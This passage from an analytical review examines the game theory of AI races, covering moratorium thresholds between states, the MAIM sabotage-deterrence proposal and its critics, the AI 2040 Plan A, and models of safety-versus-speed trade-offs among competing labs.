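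The upper threshold has no counterpart in the one-shot RAND model, where racing is always the best reply to racing. It appears in Roussel and colleagues' model because the risk there depends on who wins. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of arriving first with a safe system, so pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chance of victory. The follower in Tan's model cannot reduce the risk this way, because the leader has already deployed. A very large C can therefore stop a race by itself only if a careful state could finish ahead of a reckless one.

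Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the outcome is more uncertain. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces them to 0.81 and 5.91. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that races alone then wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formula, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

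If the route to superintelligence becomes clearer as it gets nearer, σ will fall and a pause will be harder to sustain. As σ approaches zero, the cooperation threshold for level states rises only to 2.33, while the unilateral threshold rises without limit. A mutual pause could therefore survive if C were above 2.33, but neither state would then pause while its rival raced.

### When one state is ahead

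Suppose the leader's advantage is Δ = 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. The leader now wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. Racing against a paused laggard would raise its chance only to 97%, and would bring a 15% risk of catastrophe if it won. But racing against a paused leader would more than triple the laggard's chance of winning, from 12% to 38%.

When C is 2, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing against a paused leader and only 0.12 from pausing, so it races. The leader's best reply is still to pause, which gives it 0.51 rather than 0.45 from racing. The leader keeps a 62% chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6% because an unsafe system arrives only if the laggard wins. For a leader that knows it is ahead, this contradicts the claim that a country always does better to race than to stop alone. Roussel and colleagues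 acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertainty about the size of the gap.

With this gap, the leader pauses once C exceeds 1.35, whatever the laggard does. The laggard also pauses once C exceeds 3.56, making mutual pausing the only equilibrium. For evenly matched states, that happens only when C exceeds 8.86. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium less dependent on trust, because the laggard knows that the leader would pause anyway.

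Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable. Each calls for a different policy.

| World | Stable outcome | What a moratorium would need |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | A smaller prize for winning, or a greater fear of losing control |
| Trust | Both pause; both race | Reassurance that the other side is pausing |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | A reason for the laggard to stop |
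| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A continued shared understanding of the danger |

Preemption covers the prisoner's dilemma and also cases in which only one side would exploit a pause. When C is 1 in the example above, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race regardless, so a treaty that only reassured the leader would fail.

In the world of Subversion, the obvious remedy is to share the benefits. Halving W lowers the laggard's cooperation threshold from 3.56 to 1.28, so it would pause with C at 2. Widening the lead, for instance by restricting chip exports, would raise the threshold towards 4.18 and make the laggard less willing to pause, because a state that is almost sure to lose gives up very little by gambling. But the gamble would also become less dangerous to everyone else, since at a gap of 0.5 even a racing laggard would win only about 3% of the time.

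### Why a state might want a moratorium for itself

Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven argues that the moratorium is in states' own interest, so governments need not care about humanity as a whole to support it. It contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's physicists understood the bomb's mechanism well, and a working bomb would devastate its target and not its makers. A superintelligence could perform brilliantly and still pursue goals its makers never intended, so a state could win the race without knowing whether it could control the result. The argument is that states could agree to pause without acting against their own interests, not that they will.

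In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe further risks that a state would face even if its engineers kept control of the system. They assume, as the main argument for racing does, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies can steal the technology, the project may help rivals keep up. Security tight enough to stop the spies would give a rival that cannot catch up more reason to attack. And the company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of its own country, which would make a coup much easier, even in a democracy.

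They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game, and give illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The conclusion that the race is a trust dilemma depends on T being below R. The risk of war supports that assumption for any government that values its survival. The concentration of power supports it less strongly, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

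States may also have less to gain from total victory than advocates of racing suppose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that winning everything would be worth at most 1.5 times what a state keeps under an agreement, on the view that governments care more about keeping what they have than about expanding. If an uncoordinated race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and losing is worth nothing, a state gains from cheating only when its chance of winning exceeds 1 / (0.9 × 1.5), or 74%. Two rivals can't both have a chance that high, though both might believe they do.

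This result is sensitive to the figure of 1.5. The same paper says the figure would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources as much as those they already had. At 2, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to justify cheating, and at 10, an 11% chance would be enough.

### Restraint over many rounds

A state might also hold back because it fears how its rival would respond later. Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race with many rounds. In each round, both countries choose their pace, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving. If it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. If not, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play again.

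In the earlier example with c = 10, the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every round, and that each round has a 0.9 chance of passing without AGI arriving, so they collect interim returns nine times on average. Each country gets 3 per round if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

If both countries must choose a pace at the start and keep to it, restraint fails. Mutual restraint is worth 60 + 9 × 3 = 87 to each, but a country that races alone gets 66 + 9 × 4 = 102, because its rival cannot respond.

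Now suppose that both countries adopt the grim trigger, so that one act of cheating leads to permanent racing. A country that cheats has a 0.1 chance that AGI arrives in that very round, which is worth 66 to it. Otherwise it collects 4 once and then faces mutual racing, which is worth 50 + 9 × 2 = 68. Its total is

0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × (4 + 68) = 71.4,

well short of the 87 it would get by continuing to restrain. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that has begun to race.

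The threat of retaliation stops deterring cheating when AGI is close. If the chance that AGI arrives in a given round rises from 10% to 80%, cheating is worth 63.7 and restraint only 60.75, because the race will probably be over before the other country can retaliate. With these payoffs, this happens once the chance of arrival exceeds about 62% per round. A round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection would keep the threat effective for longer.

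Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI arriving, but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. A rising chance would weaken the agreement well before the final stage, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a game with a known last round. They also assume that racing affects who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If racing made AGI arrive sooner, a country that cheated would also leave less time to punish it.

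*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) suggests that restraint could yield higher returns than racing in the interim. In its model, states and labs that share what they learn about safety draw on a common pool of knowledge, which becomes more valuable as more of them contribute. Young also warns that rivals could go to war over AGI before anyone had built it, like passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. Both points are relevant to the interim returns in the RAND model. If mutual restraint returned at least 0.67 more per round than racing unilaterally, it would be stable in the example even without retaliation.

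Young gives three conditions for lasting cooperation: the benefits of sharing must outweigh the fear of rivals' progress, inspections must be affordable, and punishments must be severe enough to deter cheating. Young only sketches the proof, which relies on a theorem for games in which every player sees what the others have done. In the model, however, audits miss one in five instances of cheating. The model also assumes that the game never ends, so the result does not address the problem that AGI arrives once and ends the game.

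In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repeated play between the United States and China adds to instability, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

### Whether states would reach the better outcome

Even if mutual restraint is an equilibrium, mutual racing usually is too. Conitzer illustrates how players might end up in the worse equilibrium with a story about two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is as flammable as they fear, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so neither would light any if the other did not. But a tenant who expects the other to light candles anyway may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks habit is the most likely cause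 of this situation. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and they kept expecting candles from each other after only large ones were available. AI developers have competed for years over less dangerous systems, and each may expect the others to keep competing.

Governments may also weigh the two dangers differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that states might see the loss of sovereignty as certain and immediate, and an AI catastrophe as only possible and distant. They would then try to avoid losing sovereignty first, even if a catastrophe would be much worse.

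Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving toward restraint. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year said AI threatened humanity's future. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

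But this is weak evidence about the value of C in Washington or Beijing, since a government can sign a declaration or open an institute without slowing down. Tan observes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were issuing warnings. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

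Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government that fears extinction would still develop superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. Going ahead is then the safer choice. To change that, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China developing superintelligence to below 10%, which is much easier than making China's restraint certain.

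*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that when a state races, its rivals become more likely to race too. A government that speeds up to guard against a rival's programme may therefore help bring about that programme.

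## The case for stability through threats of sabotage

A government that doubts its rival's promise to hold back can instead threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a national security strategy around this threat. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

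### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which might get everyone killed. They therefore expect great powers to act before a rival finishes building superintelligence. The threat of sabotage applies to bids for dominance, so states could go on developing less dangerous AI.

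Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to defend. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could reduce these weaknesses, but only with time and effort that it would rather spend on staying ahead.

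Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Their proposals are meant to make the threats more orderly. Rivals would discuss which projects they would attack, and would accept inspections. They would avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that might look like preparation for a bid for dominance. An "escalation ladder", running from covert disruption to open attack, would give a state several chances to back down.

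The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAD, a state may own the weapons and its rival strikes only in retaliation, whereas under MAIM the rival strikes before the weapon exists. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They intend it to hold off a destabilising race for some years while states develop better ways to check on each other, rather than to secure permanent peace.

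### What deterrence would need

The regime can deter a state only if its rivals can see what it is doing and recognise when it has gone too far. The state must also believe that its rivals would attack and that the attack would work. And the attacks must not start a larger war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign intelligence service would know even less.

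Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect without those inspections. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but MIRI likens that to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how states would get the information MAIM requires.

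Hendrycks's main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He thinks a recursion would take months, so rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that the line is blurred. AI already does some of the work of AI researchers, and its share can grow gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Such a line would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

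Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a country can stay well clear of that line by not attacking the power grid at all, whereas a country that wants the benefits of AI has reason to go as close to a recursion as it dares.

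How often would sabotage have to succeed? Suppose winning is worth V to a racing state and its project costs I. Sabotage stops the project with probability m, and rivals also inflict some punishment F beyond the loss of the project. Racing still pays when

(1 − m)V > I + F.

If V is 100 and I is 5, sabotage without further punishment deters the state only if it works at least 95% of the time. If it works 60% of the time, the state must also expect punishment worth at least 35 to be deterred. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which ensures the action is penalized even if it succeeds. MIRI regards denial as more stable, but doubts that sabotage could make failure likely enough. MAIM would then have to rely on attacks on targets other than AI projects, which would carry a greater risk of war.

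The evidence that sabotage is effective is limited. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a game in which even missile strikes halted AI development. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an earlier objection by him and two RAND colleagues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

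The same RAND researchers argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to divert resources to protecting its project, and might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These effects could slow a race and make it easier to monitor, but would not prevent one.

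### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

An attack has to be in the attacker's interest when the time comes, or the threat is empty. Suppose a state would lose D if its rival achieved dominance. If it attacks, there is a probability w of a war that would cost it L. Sabotage is then worthwhile when

mD > wL.

If m is 0.6 and war is no worse than domination, the state would attack unless it estimated the chance of war at more than 60%. If war were five times as bad as domination, an estimate above 12% would deter it.

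The target can influence both m and w. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that the United States could protect its projects, hide their progress and commit to massive retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review already left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Bombing a data centre would also break a strong norm, since governments regard it as an act of war and regard training an AI model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

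A false alarm could also start a war. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the alternative is worse, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They add that small early attacks would at least show where a state's limits lay before anyone did something irreversible.

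The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises a more basic objection. If the first country to develop AGI gains a nearly permanent advantage, each side has reason to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Deterrence then fails, and both countries end up in the "suicide region" of Tan's model. In the first formula above, V grows without limit, so only sabotage that was certain to work would deter either country.

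However, a larger prize also makes the threat more believable, because a state that expects to lose everything has more reason to attack. Both V and D rise with the first-mover advantage, so unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed, very high stakes could lead one state to race anyway and its rival to attack it. One reason for hope, according to MIRI, is that leaders are often averse to risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when the expected value favoured the gamble.

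Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would launch attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. This estimate is one analyst's judgement, and it doesn't include whether the standoff would last for years.

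Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether such a standoff would be desirable. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get that pause. Someone who is less worried about safety, or more worried about sharing the future with the Chinese government, might prefer that America race to build it. They would also give conflicting advice about data centres. The first might want them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate, while the second would want to fortify them.

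### When sabotage is the equilibrium

In a successful MAIM regime, the threat of sabotage means that states rarely have to carry it out, but in the first game that Root analyses, they do. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. MAIM requires each country to make its sabotage depend on the other's conduct. Neither can do so in this game because neither can wait to see what the other does, so sabotage is just a way of holding a rival back.

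Three later additions to Root's game make it less stable: repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. The figures below, which are not Root's, use one country's payoff to illustrate how this can happen and how a shared risk can reverse it.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | It alone sabotages (T) | Both sabotage (P) | Only its rival sabotages (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
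| Basic game | 10 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| With wonder weapons | 10 | 17 | 6 | −1 |
| With a shared risk costing 8 | 10 | 9 | −2 | −9 |

In the basic game, a country gains 2 by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. Wonder weapons raise the gain to 7, because the country that gets ahead can threaten the other with them. The weapons also make it more dangerous to be the only country cooperating.

Repetition can make matters worse if a lead carries over from one round to the next. Sabotage then also improves a country's position in the next round, and a country that falls behind may never be strong enough to retaliate, so an early advantage becomes more valuable. If every round instead begins with the countries level, the threat of retaliation in later rounds can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. With a grim trigger, this requires at least a one-third chance of another round in the basic game,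 and at least a 64% chance with wonder weapons.

A preemptive strike can remove the threat of retaliation. Suppose that, in a game with wonder weapons, a country sabotages its rival and has an even chance of leaving it permanently unable to respond. In each later round, the attacker gets 17 if the rival can't respond and 6 if it can, for an expected payoff of 11.5. That is more than the 10 it would get from cooperation, so no amount of patience would make it cooperate.

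Root's final game includes risks that accumulate over time, from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to 18% over 20 years. In the last row of the table, sabotage by either country exposes both to an expected loss of 8. Sabotaging a cooperative rival therefore yields 9 instead of 17, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

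Root finds that such risks could support cooperation on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from spreading. This bargain is narrower than a moratorium. Two rivals could both want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists while still competing with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat nonproliferation as a separate part of their strategy, alongside deterrence and economic competitiveness.

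### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience. Countries would disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI.

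Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when neither side could gain from a first strike because the other's weapons could survive it. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, which keeps a first strike attractive. Resilience would raise S, the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival races. In the earlier peace-and-war example, with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers from two-thirds to one-half the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back too.

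The disagreement depends partly on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields long before others. New discoveries would also need testing and manufacture before they gave a country much power. No single moment would then offer total victory, so neither side would have reason to start a war to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, protected data centres could leave rivals with no way to stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic.

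The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would also be hard to rely on, as he admits, because the two countries trust each other too little. Resilience does more to reduce the harm from a rival's weapons or a terrorist's virus than from a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his programme, but that work would have to keep up with AI development that his strategy does not slow.

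Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take survivability as the lesson of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy does not try to win the race or limit its pace. If it succeeded, a rival could gain less by winning the race, which would lower T as well as raise S. Like Mazarr's proposal, though, it would do little about the danger that a country's own AI poses to everyone.

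### An agreement with sabotage behind it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would combine sabotage with a treaty. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and disclose everything except the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

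Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains how Plan A would enforce the slowdown. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country broke the agreement, the other could shut down and destroy the violator's computing power. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

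The threat has to be strong because the plan would make cheating more rewarding over time. The plan pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow, partly because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to make safe. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

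Detection and destruction would both have to be very fast, since a delay of a few days might be too long. Forethought worries even more that a government might choose not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters attacks under MAD might therefore protect the cheater here.

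The exchange would also weaken China's position relative to the United States. Forethought calculates that China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both were reduced to their protected reserves. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to attack, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy both economies before anyone could intervene.

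Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres would tempt countries to strike first. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can survive an attack and respond later, but a government that expected to lose its data centres would have to use its advantage at once. He also points out that the plan would need the consent of Canada and Mongolia, which are sovereign countries with their own interests.

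Another critique, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan says too little about how governments would settle disputes short of destruction. Governments would want to know this before giving a rival power over their economies, particularly since the rival could use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, China might decide that it would gain from destroying both countries' chip supplies because its economy depended less on chips than America's did. The signal for an attack would also be uncertain. Radar can detect missiles, but governments might have to rely on a panel of disagreeing experts to determine whether an intelligence explosion had begun. In reply, one of the plan's authors invites proposals for better procedures and maintains that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the status quo.

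Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards reversing its order, with a ban on new computing power while AI software improves slowly. With less computing power available, a broken agreement would lead to a slower and less dangerous race, and less would depend on the threat of destruction. The drawbacks are that improved software may be harder to make safe than larger models, and that secret projects could copy it more easily. If the approach failed, governments could still allow more data centres, whereas changing course under Plan A would mean persuading them to destroy data centres they had already built.

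## The case that competing labs need a common rule

Unlike great powers, labs within one country answer to a government that can set a common rule, a limit on development that binds every lab at once. Advocates argue that competition makes each lab take more risk than it would choose if its rivals were equally careful, and that a lab can do little about this by slowing down alone.

### Trading safety for speed

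*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the first formal version of the argument. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

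A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

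s = μ / (en),

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. The risk of disaster therefore rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as μ grows, because a large μ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

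| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

They were surprised to find that more information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to set its precautions for an average race. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will cut safety to make up for its weakness. This leads to disaster mainly when every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so even two very capable teams will take risks if they are closely matched.

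The pattern has exceptions. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

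Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches where taking risks adds little speed. Secrecy might help in some races, but it would make agreements harder to reach. In 2013 they thought researchers were close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs that compare their models on public benchmarks are presumably much closer to the case where everyone knows everything.

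The model leaves out the cost of racing, since a team can gain speed only by giving up safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. Later models keep this assumption but add budgets.

### Why more firms spend less on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

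When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

In a hypothetical example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it safely, and doom is a loss of 300 for every firm. Achieving AGI is worthwhile only if the risk of doom is below 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%. If two firms race with a 10% risk, the winner's expected payoff is 90 − 30 = 60, but if five firms race with a 30% risk, it falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

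Yet none of the five firms gains by leaving if its exit would not change the risk. A firm that leaves still expects to lose 90 from doom. A firm that stays also has a one-in-five chance of a prize with an expected value of 70, which raises its expected payoff from −90 to −76. The expected loss from doom is the same either way, so it does not affect the choice, as with the countries in Tan's suicide region. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest this may be why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

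Several policies follow, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each improves welfare only under some conditions. Consolidation helps because firms put less of their resources into speed when they have fewer competitors. Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry by leaving firms too little to devote to safety. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

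A firm that could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach would lead its rivals to slow down too, and every firm could end up better off. A government project might have a similar effect if it put safety first, but if it raced, it would only add another competitor.

### A calibrated race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule would make by modeling a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

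Safety knowledge grows month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research reduces the later hazard rate (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) by 64%. Delay also means that dangerous systems are in use for more months, but the added knowledge outweighs this. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

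Gan defines the "value of a month" as how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over the takeoff period. This value is high when labs are moving fast and falls as they slow down. Labs keep slowing until another month of delay is no longer worth what they lose by waiting.

A month's delay lowers a racing lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5% because rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. The delay makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of the safety benefit. It therefore stops delaying when the total benefit of another month falls to 8.25%, because its third then equals the 2.75% it loses. A common rule accounts for the whole benefit and has all three labs delay together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The labs then keep delaying until the total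 benefit of another month falls to 0.25%.

In general, racing labs stop slowing when the value of a month equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of the prize instead of 33%.

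The table also includes two hypothetical races, each with one of the two causes of excess speed removed.

| Case | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
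| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule nearly halts research by limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. Labs still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By then it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than a racing lab used for research at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best limit would be 7.7%, which would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

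The rule in this calculation maximises the three labs' combined payoff and ignores effects on anyone else. So even an industry that cared only about its own payoff would want to slow down drastically if it could make every lab comply.

### How much the prize and the shared hazard each contribute

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points by removing the contest for the prize and making labs count all the hazard they add. The share of the reduction due to removing the contest depends on which change comes first. If the contest disappears first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If labs first count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the reduction. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%.

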